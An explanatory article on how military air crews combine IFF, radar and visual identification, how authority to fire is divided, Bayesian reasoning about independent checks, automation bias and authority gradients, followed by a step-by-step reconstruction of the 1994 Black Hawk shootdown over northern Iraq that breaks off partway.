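# How military crews weigh sensor data against visual identification, and when they defer to rank

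## How military crews identify an aircraft and who may decide

Combat identification is the process of establishing whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, well enough to decide whether to fire. In air operations, crews usually first detect the object as a radar echo many miles away, and the people who must classify it are spread across fighter cockpits, radar aircraft, warships and ground headquarters. They use electronic identification, which relies on signals such as radar returns or coded radio replies, and visual identification, in which a person looks at the object directly or through a camera. The two methods can give conflicting results, and the crew member who notices the conflict may have no authority to act on it.

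A crew can mistake a friend or a neutral for an enemy, or an enemy for a friend. The first mistake is common enough to matter in war. In *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, counted 35 deaths from friendly fire among the 148 US combat deaths of the 1991 Gulf War. The office also reviewed earlier incidents and found that very few came from mechanical malfunction alone, and that in almost all of them somebody decided to attack and was wrong about the target.

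Operation Provide Comfort shows how crews divide the work. Beginning in 1991, a coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from Iraq north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds there. On April 14, 1994, two US F-15 fighters on that mission shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, later examined the operation's orders and crew positions in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

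### One contact, from first echo to declaration

On an ordinary morning of that operation, an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) aircraft takes off about two hours before most of the other aircraft and circles over Turkey, just north of the no-fly zone. It carries a large radar and a crew that tracks air traffic and directs fighters. Two F-15s then enter the zone first to "sanitize" it, meaning they search it by radar and electronic means. Under the operation's rules, no other aircraft should be there before them, so a slow radar echo inside the zone when they arrive is already odd.

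A radar echo gives an aircraft's position and movement and very little else. The AWACS crew joins successive echoes into a track, which can show where the aircraft has been. If the radar tracked an aircraft from its takeoff at an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that it is hostile. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) points out that this history is easily lost. An aircraft may fly behind a mountain, or so close to another that the radar shows them as one object, and when a separate echo reappears, nobody can say which airfield the aircraft came from.

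Both the AWACS and the fighters can then send the contact a coded radio question. A valid reply normally identifies it as friendly. Without one, the surveillance technicians on the AWACS use an identification matrix, a fixed sequence of tests. Senior Airman Raechelle Lord, who did this work, told News On 6 (2017) that every type of aircraft has its own parameters and that crews follow the matrix step by step to eliminate candidates. They also compare the track with the day's flight schedule and known friendly flights.

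Crews can sometimes identify an aircraft from a record and a radio call. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Sandbox Sentries* recounts a flight on which a line on an AWACS commander's display showed the range and bearing to an unidentified target. Someone suggested it was a B-52 bomber. The air surveillance officer confirmed that a B-52 had just left a refueling tanker and radioed it by its call sign, and the pilot answered.

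If the contact stays unknown, the crew can send fighters to look. The pilots fly past, try to recognize the type and read the markings, and report. Someone then declares the contact friendly or hostile, or leaves it as unknown. Unknown is a legitimate result and may lead to another pass.

After a target is declared hostile, someone must still decide whether to attack it, since it may be out of range or less urgent than another. The Office of Technology Assessment treated detection, classification, decision and attack as successive steps, and argued that correct information at any step could prevent a mistaken shot. Different remedies can therefore prevent some of the same mistakes. Advocates of better knowledge of where friendly units are and advocates of better identification equipment might each claim that their remedy would prevent 75 percent of cases, and both might be right.

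### IFF, and why silence proves little

The coded question and answer is called identification friend or foe (IFF). In the Mark XII system, which US aircraft carried in 1994, an interrogator points its antenna where the radar points and sends a pair of pulses at 1.03 gigahertz. A transponder on the other aircraft identifies the type of question (the "mode") from the gap between the pulses and replies at 1.09 gigahertz. The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 codes.

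Provide Comfort used several transponder modes. Mode I gave a general friendly signal with 32 codes. One code was for use inside the no-fly zone and another for use outside it, so crews had to change the setting when they crossed the boundary. Mode II identified the individual aircraft. Mode III, which civilian airliners also use, is not secure, and crews did not use it inside the zone. Mode IV is encrypted. The transponder replies only to signals it can validate, and both aircraft must have compatible keys loaded beforehand.

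A valid reply in Mode IV, which is encrypted, is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, although an enemy could in principle record or guess replies. *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), from the US services' joint tactics office, the ALSA Center, still ranked Mode IV as the primary means of identifying friendly platforms. It also listed what commanders might change if they could not rely on Mode IV, including the identification matrix, the rules for firing and the zones in which missiles may engage. The Air Force has since tested a successor, Mode 5, on AWACS aircraft with F-15s.

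An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a neutral without the equipment, or a friend whose transponder has failed or holds the wrong key. In the early 1990s, military users thought the Mark XII was easy to jam, and few US allies had it. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had switched off their transponders as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that any reply, even to a friendly signal, would give them away.

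Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 95 of 100 aircraft in an area are friendly and that one friend in twenty fails to reply. About five friends will be silent, as will the five hostile aircraft, so a silent contact is roughly as likely to be friendly as hostile. If half of the hundred are hostile instead, the silent group contains fifty enemies and two or three friends. Silence makes an aircraft more likely to be hostile in both cases, but whether it comes close to justifying a shot depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft in the area. The Office of Technology Assessment drew the same conclusion for wars in which the United States dominates the air, where an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly and its failure to answer would probably not justify firing.

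### The other sources

IFF can only confirm friends. To positively identify an enemy, crews need evidence that does not depend on the target's cooperation. They can listen for its radio and radar transmissions, because each set has characteristic frequencies and pulse patterns, but this fails if the aircraft is not transmitting. They can also analyze the radar echo. The spinning blades inside a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the returning waves in a way that is typical of that engine. This works only from favorable angles, and it identifies the engine rather than the aircraft. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport, for example, use the same engine. High-resolution radar, still in development in 1993, was expected to pick out an aircraft's separate reflecting surfaces, but it would require a catalog of every potentially hostile type from every angle.

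All of these techniques can establish an aircraft's type, but crews need to know whose aircraft it is. In Europe during the Cold War, knowing the type was nearly the same as knowing the side. In the Gulf War, however, Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France, a coalition member.

Crews can use schedules and airspace rules to identify aircraft by exclusion. In Operation Provide Comfort, a daily Air Tasking Order listed flying times and IFF codes, and an Airspace Control Order set the procedures for all aircrews. Elsewhere, air defenders may close a strip of airspace to friendly aircraft so that missile crews can treat whatever enters as hostile. Exclusion gives a strong presumption as long as the list is complete and everyone has the current copy, and neither is assured. The Black Hawks' entry in the Air Tasking Order read "as required," with no times, because their schedules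 were uncertain. During the Gulf War, the Air Force and Navy had trouble transmitting the orders to each other, partly because their radios were not always compatible.

Crews also judge a track by where it came from, where it is heading and what it is flying with. They label an aircraft hostile if it flies in formation with a known enemy, which the services informally call guilt by association. The inference is usually right, but it would mislabel a friendly fighter that is chasing the enemy. Expectations also affect these judgments. Analysis of training exercises showed that air defense gunners who had just been attacked by "hostile" aircraft were much more likely to judge the next one hostile, though they had not been taught to do so.

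Visual identification can fail, even though it seems the most direct source. US Army training teaches soldiers to compare an aircraft's wings, engines, fuselage and tail, a method known as WEFT. When the Army updated its manual, the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, observed that classification and publishing delays leave the catalog of aircraft incomplete. Distance, speed and viewing angle are bigger problems. From straight ahead or behind, the Soviet-built Su-27 fighter resembles the US Navy's F-14. A pilot who sees the outline clearly may still miss the markings, and then knows no more about who owns the aircraft than he would from a good radar.

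### Who holds the information, and who can stop a shot

*Countering Air and Missile Threats*, a 2017 US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine publication that has since been revised, groups "identification, commit, and engagement authorities" under one heading. In ordinary usage, identification authority is the power to label a contact, commit authority is the power to send fighters toward it, and engagement authority is the power to permit firing. One person may hold all three, or they may be divided among people who have never met.

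In a pair of fighters, the flight lead directs the intercept, judges whether the rules permit a shot, and can tell the wingman to fire. He has his own radar, IFF interrogator and eyesight, along with radio reports from the AWACS crew. The wingman has the same instruments and a different line of sight, and can say that he has not identified the target. The flight lead need not outrank the wingman, who in the 1994 shootdown was the squadron's commander.

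The AWACS crew could see more of the airspace and had a more elaborate hierarchy. A mission crew commander had overall responsibility for the mission, while the pilot commanded the aircraft itself. Mission crew commanders have usually worked first as weapons controllers and then as senior directors, according to a 552nd Air Control Wing profile. In 1994, the mission crew commander oversaw an air surveillance officer, whose technicians identified and monitored aircraft that did not belong to the operation, and a senior director, who supervised the controllers of aircraft that did. One controller handled traffic to and from the no-fly zone, another handled refueling, and a third handled everything inside the zone, including the fighters.

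The division is sensible for routine traffic but awkward when fighters fail to recognize a friendly aircraft. The fighters treat it as an unknown, which makes it the surveillance section's business, while the controllers treat it as one of their own flights. The controller who spoke to the aircraft at the border may also not be the one now talking to the fighters, in which case the aircraft is protected only if the first controller's information reaches the second.

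Controllers and their senior director could influence an engagement mainly through what they told the pilots. The express power to stop one belonged to the Airborne Command Element, a major or lieutenant colonel also aboard, who represented the air commander and whom crews called "Duke" on the radio. In daily operations he answered to the air component's director of operations, who also worked through a Mission Director on the ground at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey. The Airspace Control Order made direction from either the Mission Director or the Airborne Command Element final. It also required aircrews to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, or to the AWACS crew if he was unavailable. He would tell the Mission Director, who would tell the director of operations. Officials told GAO that they had designed this procedure to slow encounters and give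 headquarters time to check.

An Airborne Command Element had used the power about a week before the shootdown. He overheard F-15 pilots preparing to engage an aircraft, judged that it was outside the no-fly zone and might be bait for a trap, and told them to stop. They did not respond to several calls and turned back only when he ordered them to their patrol point or to base. The director of operations backed him and told the F-15 representative that his word was final. A former air component commander later testified to the accident investigators that the Airborne Command Element "had no decision-making authority." GAO found that testimony inaccurate because the order and better-placed witnesses contradicted it. But the power was, at the least, an uncertain safeguard if a recent commander of the force believed it did not exist.

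On a warship, all of this happens in one place. The people who read the IFF display, the people who assign missiles and the officer who can order them to fire may sit within a few steps of one another in the combat information center, the room where the crew watches sensors and controls weapons. The captain is also aboard and can make the decision personally. Information has less far to travel, but the ship often has no pilot near the contact who can look at it, and the crew will itself be hit if it wrongly holds fire.

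### Rules of engagement and the demand for a look

Rules of engagement are orders that state when and under what conditions forces may fire. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Major Dawn Eflein's legal analysis of the 1994 case, describes them as serving political, military and legal purposes. Peacetime rules generally allow force only against a hostile act or a clear demonstration of hostile intent, and only as much as the threat requires. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight. Identification matters far more in this second case because the decision to fire depends almost entirely on it, whereas under peacetime rules harmless behavior can still protect a misidentified aircraft.

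The rules also determine whether crews presume that an unidentified aircraft is hostile. US Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier in wartime treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat, because a single attacker getting through could disable the ship. Fighters defending a wide area behind several layers of defense could presume the opposite, since the next layer might catch whatever they let pass. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes a similar pattern in individual shooters, who require less certainty the more danger they feel, so being closer to a target does not guarantee accuracy. In US Army tank exercises, mistaken attacks on friends became rarer as the range shortened, then rose sharply at very short range, where crews were fighting in a melee.

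Commanders tend to require visual identification where friendly and neutral traffic is heavy, few enemies are flying and a delay does little harm. Provide Comfort met these conditions, and its pilots had to attempt a visual identification when electronic means failed. The requirement is more dangerous against capable enemy fighters, because a pilot who must see the target gives up the reach of his radar-guided missiles and flies into range of the enemy's. US crews over Vietnam usually worked under that restriction, whereas F-15 crews in the Gulf War could fire beyond visual range when electronic sources, including the AWACS, supported a hostile identification. In 1985, a House committee had proposed slowing missile purchases until identification equipment caught up with the missiles' range.

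Orders not to fire, like strict identification requirements, can protect enemy aircraft as well as friendly ones. Patriot missile batteries in the Gulf War were under standing orders not to fire at aircraft. They shot down no friendly planes, although many strayed into their areas, but they contributed essentially nothing to defense against enemy planes. Some critics alleged that overly strict identification requirements in the same war let an Iraqi fighter escape and then shoot down a US jet. The Defense Department was uncertain but believed that a surface-to-air missile had brought the jet down.

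## Theory: how identifications should be combined, and why people defer

A crew that gets no IFF reply from an aircraft, and then hears a pilot call it a hostile type, has two pieces of evidence, and neither settles the matter. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the chance that the aircraft is hostile in light of both. The rule is simplest in odds. A 5 percent chance of hostile is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds once:

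odds of hostile afterwards = odds of hostile beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of getting it if the aircraft is hostile, divided by the probability of getting it if the aircraft is friendly. Evidence with a ratio of 9 multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by nine. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate.

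### A silent contact, worked through

In an example with invented numbers, 5 percent of the unidentified contacts in an area are hostile. A hostile aircraft fails to give a valid IFF reply with probability 0.99, and a friendly one with probability 0.10. The lack of a valid reply has a likelihood ratio of 9.9, so it raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 1:19 to about 0.52:1, a 34 percent chance. The flight lead then flies past and calls the aircraft a hostile type. He makes that call on 90 percent of hostile aircraft and, by mistake, on 10 percent of friendly ones, so its likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise to about 4.7:1, an 82 percent chance.

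Counting aircraft gives the same result. Of 1,000 contacts, 50 are hostile and 950 are friendly. Nearly all the hostile aircraft stay silent, and so do 95 of the friendly ones. The lead correctly calls about 45 of the silent enemies hostile, but he also calls nine or ten of the silent friends hostile. Friends therefore make up about 18 percent of the silent aircraft he calls hostile, even though he judges nine aircraft in ten correctly.

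Suppose the wingman then looks and also calls the aircraft hostile. If he judges independently and is as accurate as the lead, the odds rise ninefold again and the chance that it is hostile reaches about 98 percent. If he only echoes the lead, he would have made the same call whatever the aircraft was, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 82 percent.

Suppose instead that an AWACS controller had told the fighters that friendly aircraft were working in the area, which lowered the prior chance that the aircraft was hostile to 0.5 percent. The same silence and the same visual call would then raise that chance to only 31 percent, so the aircraft would more likely be a friend than an enemy. The controller's message changes the odds by a factor of about ten, slightly more than the pilot's visual call does.

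| Evidence so far | Chance of hostile, no warning from the controller | Chance of hostile, after the controller's warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% |
| No IFF reply | 34% | 5% |
| Lead calls it hostile | 82% | 31% |
| Wingman echoes the lead | 82% | 31% |
| Wingman agrees independently | 98% | 80% |

### What makes a second identification independent

An independent check is a second identification whose errors have different causes from those of the first. Copying the first identification is the most obvious way to lose independence, and even partial copying weakens the check considerably. If the wingman repeats the lead's call half the time and judges for himself the other half, his agreement raises the chance that the call is right from 82 percent to only about 89 percent, compared with 98 percent if he always judged for himself.

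Observers who never speak to each other can also share a cause of error. If two fighters interrogate the same aircraft while its transponder holds the wrong code, neither gets a reply. A crew that counted the two missing replies as separate evidence would put the chance that the aircraft is hostile at 84 percent before anyone had seen it, when the correct figure is still close to 34 percent. Two pilots who look from the same angle, or who learned aircraft types from the same incomplete catalog, are likely to make the same mistake.

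*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston 1999), a study for US missile defense planners, applied Bayes' rule to a set of invented sources that included IFF, a pilot's eyes and a shared data network. Ralston noted that a ground observer's eyesight should not depend on whether the aircraft's transponder works. Treating the network as independent is riskier, because an identification it carries may rest on an earlier sighting or IFF attempt. In his examples, adding three independent but unexceptional sources cut the share of friends wrongly declared hostile from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent, with half of all enemies correctly declared in both cases. He left correlated sources for later research.

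NATO built the same multiplication into a draft standard for combining identification data. Stroscher and Schneider tested a prototype in a German air control center (*Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*). The software turns each source's report into a set of likelihoods and multiplies them. It applies the expected mix of forces only once, and sites exchange their reports before anyone interprets them as friendly or hostile. Crews who talk by radio have no such safeguard. If a controller says "probably hostile" instead of "no reply," he has already mixed his own expectations into the evidence, and a pilot who adds the same expectations counts them twice. The multiplication is valid only if the sources err independently, and NATO's *STANAG 4162* (2009), a later edition of the standard, has a chapter on dependencies.

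Crews may also mistake the absence of an identification for agreement. In Ralston's hypothetical example, an observer answers "cannot identify" for 40 percent of friends and 40 percent of enemies, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither. Similarly, a wingman who reports only that he can see the aircraft gives no evidence of whose it is. Weak evidence can still be useful. Newman and Mitzel (2024) observe that sensor systems usually discard data too poor to support a decision alone, even though the data could reinforce or contradict what other sensors found. A crew member's hesitant "that doesn't look right" is similar evidence.

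### Where to set the threshold

However well a crew combines its evidence, someone must decide how much is enough to call an aircraft hostile. Signal detection theory describes this choice for anyone sorting ambiguous signals into two classes. An observer who calls an aircraft hostile scores a hit if it is hostile and a false alarm if it is friendly. An observer who doesn't make the call either misses an enemy or correctly rejects a friend. Some friends look more threatening than some enemies, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) stress in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that an observer with given evidence cannot reduce misses without increasing false alarms. Better radar or a closer look can reduce both errors. Stricter rules of engagement, applied to the same evidence, reduce false alarms but increase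 misses.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If correct calls cost nothing, a crew should call an aircraft hostile only when

odds of hostile > cost of calling a friend hostile ÷ cost of failing to call an enemy hostile

If the two errors are equally bad, any probability above 50 percent is enough, so the 82 percent in the example justifies the call. If calling a friend hostile is nine times worse, the crew needs more than 90 percent. The lead's call alone is then not enough, but a wingman's independent agreement raises the probability above that threshold.

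Ralston's main example uses costs in about that proportion and assumes that 90 percent of the traffic is friendly. The lowest-cost rule declared fewer than one friend in a thousand hostile, but it also declared only 13 percent of the enemies hostile. It put most of the other enemies in the category "unknown-assume enemy," which does not normally lead to an attack. When he made the traffic 99 percent friendly, the lowest-cost rule never declared anything hostile. Even if all four sources indicated an enemy, the aircraft had a 27 percent chance of being friendly. His probabilities and costs are invented, like those above, but for any set of imperfect sources there is some mix of traffic at which crews should not fire on identification alone.

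Commanders seldom write such thresholds down. They issue verbal rules, for instance that crews may engage if visual or radar recognition indicates an enemy and neither IFF nor the network indicates a friend. Ralston objects that a rule like this depends on unstated assumptions about how common enemies are and how harmful each mistake is. The rule can therefore stay in force after the assumptions have stopped being true. Lynn and colleagues report that people in signal detection tasks also bring their own expectations and do not easily move their thresholds when the payoffs change. If that holds for crews, those who trained for a war against a capable air force will be too quick to call aircraft hostile on a policing mission, even with a correct briefing.

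No crew does this arithmetic in flight, and nobody could supply accurate numbers for it. Ralston thought reliable estimates of each source's performance were the hardest thing to obtain, since performance varies with range, altitude and viewing angle. He suggested using a panel of experts as a stopgap. A single percentage also hides how much evidence it is based on. Fifty percent may mean that good sources disagree or that there are no sources. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* proposes a different method, partly so that operators can see ignorance as well as uncertainty. The exact figures matter less for judging a crew's conduct than which facts should have changed the crew's assessment, in which direction, and roughly by how much.

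### The price of a second confirmation

Commanders who worry about false alarms can require two independent hostile calls before anyone fires. With the example's pilots, this rule cuts false hostile calls from 10 percent of friends to 1 percent, because both pilots must make the same mistake. It also cuts correct hostile calls from 90 percent of enemies to 81 percent, because both must recognize the enemy. A single pilot could reach the same 1 percent by being stricter, but he would then recognize only about 59 percent of enemies, if his impressions follow the bell curves that signal detection models usually assume. The second pilot's call therefore adds information.

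Whether that is acceptable depends on what share of the contacts are enemies. If 50 of 1,000 contacts are enemies, the requirement keeps about 85 friends from being called hostile and loses four or five correct calls on enemies. If 500 are enemies, it spares 45 friends and loses 45 correct calls. The trade is well worth making in the first case, but it brings no net benefit in the second if the two errors are equally bad.

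The calculation also leaves out time. In DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999), Army Major Bill McKean, who managed a US program to test identification equipment, warned that a crew that waits until it is close enough to be sure of a target's identity has lost its advantage.

If the second person only repeats the first call, the false alarm rate stays at 10 percent despite the requirement, while everyone involved believes it is 1 percent. The crew may then fire with more confidence than a single pilot would have had. An investigator who finds that two people agreed therefore needs to know whether the second would have disagreed if the aircraft had been different.

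### Trust in instruments, too much and too little

Theories of reliance are meant to explain why people give a source more or less weight than its accuracy justifies. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and extended it to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust leads people to misuse a system by relying on it where it fails, and distrust leads them to reject help they should accept.

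Lee and See also distinguish the resolution of trust from its specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When it is poor, a large drop in a system's reliability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function at a particular moment or to the whole system. A pilot who is right to trust IFF in general may be wrong to rely on the lack of a reply near a boundary where friendly crews have to change codes. The theory predicts that crews will rely on a source according to its usual performance, and will keep doing so in unusual conditions unless training or feedback has shown them where it fails. Evidence that crews adjust to local conditions without such training or feedback would count against it.

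Lee and See separate trust from action because workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. A crew with no time to do anything else may follow an instrument it distrusts. An accident report that records only actions is therefore not enough to establish what the crew trusted.

Automation bias, a narrower idea, means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on incorrect guidance, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. The theory predicts that identification crews will accept a wrong label even when another display shows contrary evidence, and that they will look less closely at contacts the system has not flagged. It also predicts that people may rely less critically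 on a more accurate system, because they seldom have reason to check it. A single case of a crew following a wrong output does not show bias, because following a source that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes lead to an error. The stronger test is whether people do worse with the faulty advice than with none.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, rejecting an automated output that should be followed. Crews prone to it will replace a correct machine identification with a wrong one of their own, and will give the same advice more weight if they believe it came from a human analyst. Hindsight can also mislead here, because a crew that wrongly overrides a system may have had sound reasons. Whether the override shows aversion depends on what the crew could have known about the system's reliability.

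Theory does not settle whether soldiers will rely on machines too much (automation bias) or too little (aversion). Kahn and colleagues give reasons to expect either more or less automation bias among officers. Officers may over-rely on machines because combat rewards speed, because they know their own limits, and because few understand how the systems fail. They may also rely on machines more sensibly than civilians do, since training teaches them to use decision aids and their lives may depend on using them well. Their experiment supported the second view, as West Point cadets were better calibrated than the general public. Strong automation bias toward a system rules out aversion to it, but a person without the bias is not necessarily averse.

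### Expectation, rank and silence

A pilot who expects an enemy is more likely to report one. This is partly sound, because expectations are the prior odds in Bayes' rule and should count. It becomes an error when expectation also changes what the pilot sees, or thinks he sees, and he then treats the sighting as fresh evidence. Suppose that hearing "no IFF reply" makes the lead in the example more ready to see a hostile outline, so that he miscalls 30 percent of friends as hostile instead of 10. His call then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile is about 61 percent, although he may feel just as certain as before.

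This theory predicts that crews who misidentify something will tend to see what their briefing led them to expect. Observers who share a briefing will make the same errors, so a wingman is a less independent check than he seems. The theory also predicts that telling crews about friendly traffic will improve both their perception and their prior odds. Researchers can test this by giving people different briefings and showing them the same images. A single accident is rarely enough to test it, because a pilot who saw correctly but set a low threshold may give the same report as one who misperceived.

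The authority gradient, the difference in rank or standing between crew members, affects whether a junior member's correct observation reaches the person who needs it. The theory predicts that juniors with contrary information will hint, ask questions or say nothing, especially when the gap is wide and the senior has already announced a conclusion. It also predicts that they will speak more freely to their equals. Formal rank is only part of the gradient. When a flight lead is junior to his wingman, as in the 1994 shootdown, which of them defers may depend on whether they go by role or rank. Lee and See note that cultures differ in respect for authority, and that people trust some roles, such as engineer, because of the training and regulation behind them, without knowing the individual. A pilot may trust "the AWACS" in the same way.

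A steep gradient also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose the lead who has called the aircraft hostile has a wingman who judges accurately nine times in ten and objects whenever he believes the aircraft is friendly. If this wingman says nothing, his silence is evidence as strong as an independent hostile call, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile rises from 82 to 98 percent. If he voices only one in five of his objections, his silence raises the chance to just 85 percent, so a lead who takes it for assent will be far too confident.

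Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. It does not depend on differences in rank, so it predicts silence among equals as well. It also predicts that adding people who can see a contact will not reliably add protection, especially if orders leave unclear whose job it is to speak. Suppose a controller with sole responsibility for a track would challenge a doubtful call 80 percent of the time. If five controllers share the track and each is only 20 percent likely to speak, the chance that anyone does is about 67 percent. The theory therefore suggests making one named person responsible for the challenge. If crews with clearly assigned duties stay silent as often as those without, something else must explain the silence.

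All of these accounts could explain the same controller's silence. He may have feared contradicting a superior, assumed that a colleague would speak, believed the fighters had better information, or never connected the track on his screen with the aircraft under discussion. These possibilities leave different evidence. Fear of a superior should show up as doubts shared with peers, while misplaced trust should show up as no doubt at all. A controller who never made the connection would have had no contrary information to withhold. Without such evidence, fitting a theory to the silence after the event does little to explain it.

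### When deferring is right

Deferring is often the accurate choice. Suppose the lead is right 90 percent of the time and an inexperienced wingman 70 percent, and the lead calls the silent aircraft in the example hostile while the wingman calls it friendly. Bayes' rule still gives a 67 percent chance that it is hostile, so a wingman who wants only to choose the likelier label should accept the lead's. Deferring to instruments can be accurate too, since a valid encrypted IFF reply is better evidence that an aircraft is friendly than most glimpses through a canopy.

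Crews also divide the work because no one can do all of it. Lee and See point out that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical. A controller who re-examined every identification by the surveillance section would have no time to control fighters. Superiors may know more about the situation from intelligence or other radio channels, and may have good reasons they lack time to explain. When a missile is minutes from a ship, discussing likelihood ratios can do more harm than the error it would prevent.

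None of this justifies withholding the observation. When the wingman disagrees with the lead, the chance that the target is hostile falls from 82 percent to 67. If the crew needs 75 percent to fire, they make another pass instead of shooting, even though the lead is still more likely to be right. The wingman can defer on the decision and still report what he saw, preferably before he hears the lead's answer. If he changes his report to match the lead's, the lead loses that evidence and has no way of knowing it.

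The risk of deferring also depends on whether a crew is told to hold fire or told that a target is hostile. Where enemies are rare and another pass is safe, a crew loses little by obeying a mistaken order to hold fire, whereas acting on a mistaken hostile call can kill everyone aboard a friendly aircraft. When a ship is under attack, however, obeying a mistaken order to hold fire may get its own crew killed.

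## Accident investigation: the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown step by step

On April 14, 1994, two F-15 pilots over northern Iraq got almost no answer from their IFF sets, looked at two helicopters for a few seconds each, and shot them down about eight minutes after first detecting them. The wingman had not recognized the type of helicopter and did not say so. An Aircraft Accident Investigation Board under Air Force Major General James Andrus spent six weeks investigating, took testimony from 137 witnesses and studied recordings from the aircraft. Three years later, GAO staff reviewed the Board's work and interviewed over 160 people, including both pilots, but did not reinvestigate the shootdown, so their agreement with the Board on most points is only partly independent. The AWACS tape is the best evidence of what the AWACS crew could have seen, but investigators relied on the lead pilot's testimony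 for his IFF queries.

The Virginian-Pilot (1994) printed the investigators' chronology in local time, with the visual pass at 11:28. Other accounts put it at 10:28, which fits Turkish time, an hour behind Iraq's that spring. The National Interest's *Tragedy*, an article based on Steve Davies's history of F-15 units, puts it at 07:28, apparently in Greenwich time. All times below are Iraqi time.

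| Time | Black Hawk crews | F-15 pilots | AWACS controllers | Airborne Command Element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:21 to 10:54 | Report entering the no-fly zone, stop at Zakhu, report leaving for Irbil | Take off from Incirlik | Acknowledge the reports and label the track as friendly helicopters | Has the friendly symbol on his screen |
| 11:11 to 11:15 | Fly into mountains | Ask for any new information | Lose the helicopters' radar and IFF returns | Answers that he has none |
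| 11:22 | Fly on, unable to hear the fighters | Report an unknown contact 40 miles away | Answer "clean there" | Makes no call |
| 11:25 | Same | Report the contact again at about 20 miles | Confirm a radar contact; friendly IFF returns are appearing in the same place | Makes no call |
| 11:28 | Same | Lead calls two Hinds; wingman says "Tally two" | Acknowledge "Hinds" | Hears the call and considers whether it is a trap |
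| 11:30 | Both helicopters destroyed | Fire one missile each | Make no call | Makes no call |

### Before the fighters arrived

The two Black Hawks left Diyarbakir in Turkey at about 9:22 with ten crew members. They picked up 16 passengers at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, where the coalition had a coordination center that dealt with the Kurds and the Iraqi military. The center's American commander was about to hand over to a successor and wanted to introduce him to Kurdish leaders. The Independent listed the dead as 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turkish officers, two British and one French.

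The AWACS crew tracked the helicopters well at first. They had them on radar and radio soon after takeoff and saw that at least two IFF modes were working. When the pilots reported crossing into the no-fly zone, the en route controller, who handled traffic to and from the zone, labeled the helicopters as friendly on the display. He did so again at 10:54, when the pilots radioed that they were leaving Zakhu for Irbil, about 120 miles away.

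He and the senior director did not correct the helicopters' Mode I code, which was meant for aircraft outside the zone. They also left the helicopters on the en route radio frequency, although the fighters would use a different one inside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code while flying inside the zone, and that nobody had told them it was wrong. The frequency mattered more, because it kept the helicopter crews from hearing the F-15 pilots describe two unknown contacts, so they had no chance to identify themselves.

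The fighter pilots knew much less. The day's Air Tasking Order listed the Black Hawks without flight times, which the command began including only after the shootdown, and the pilots expected to be the first into the zone. According to Andrus's published opinion, neither the task force staff nor the air component staff asked for or received timely, detailed plans for the helicopter flights. Other crews normally learned where the Black Hawks were only if the helicopters radioed the AWACS crew and that crew passed their position on, and the fighter pilots' orders provided no backup if this relay failed.

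At 11:11 or 11:12, the helicopters flew into mountainous terrain and their radar returns disappeared from the AWACS screens. An air surveillance officer noticed and sent an electronic arrow to the senior director's display, where it blinked for a minute and disappeared without a response. At 11:21, the controller for the no-fly zone, who believed that the helicopters had landed, asked whether he could remove their symbols. The senior director agreed, and the crew deleted its reminder of the Black Hawks one minute before the fighter pilots first asked about them.

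At about 11:15, the F-15 lead had also made the required call to the Airborne Command Element before entering the zone. He asked whether there was anything new since his briefing and was told there was not. This was the easiest moment for someone to mention the helicopters, because nobody was intercepting anything yet.

### Two reports of an unknown contact

Captain Eric Wickson led the pair of F-15s. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, commanded their squadron. They entered northern Iraq at 11:20. Two minutes later, Wickson reported a low, slow-moving radar contact 40 miles ahead.

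The zone controller answered "clean there," meaning that his radar showed nothing at that location. This was true, since the mountains were hiding the helicopters. But a pilot could easily take his answer to mean that no friendly aircraft were known to be in the area, which was false. Less than half an hour earlier, his crew had acknowledged two friendly helicopters setting out in that direction, but he did not mention them.

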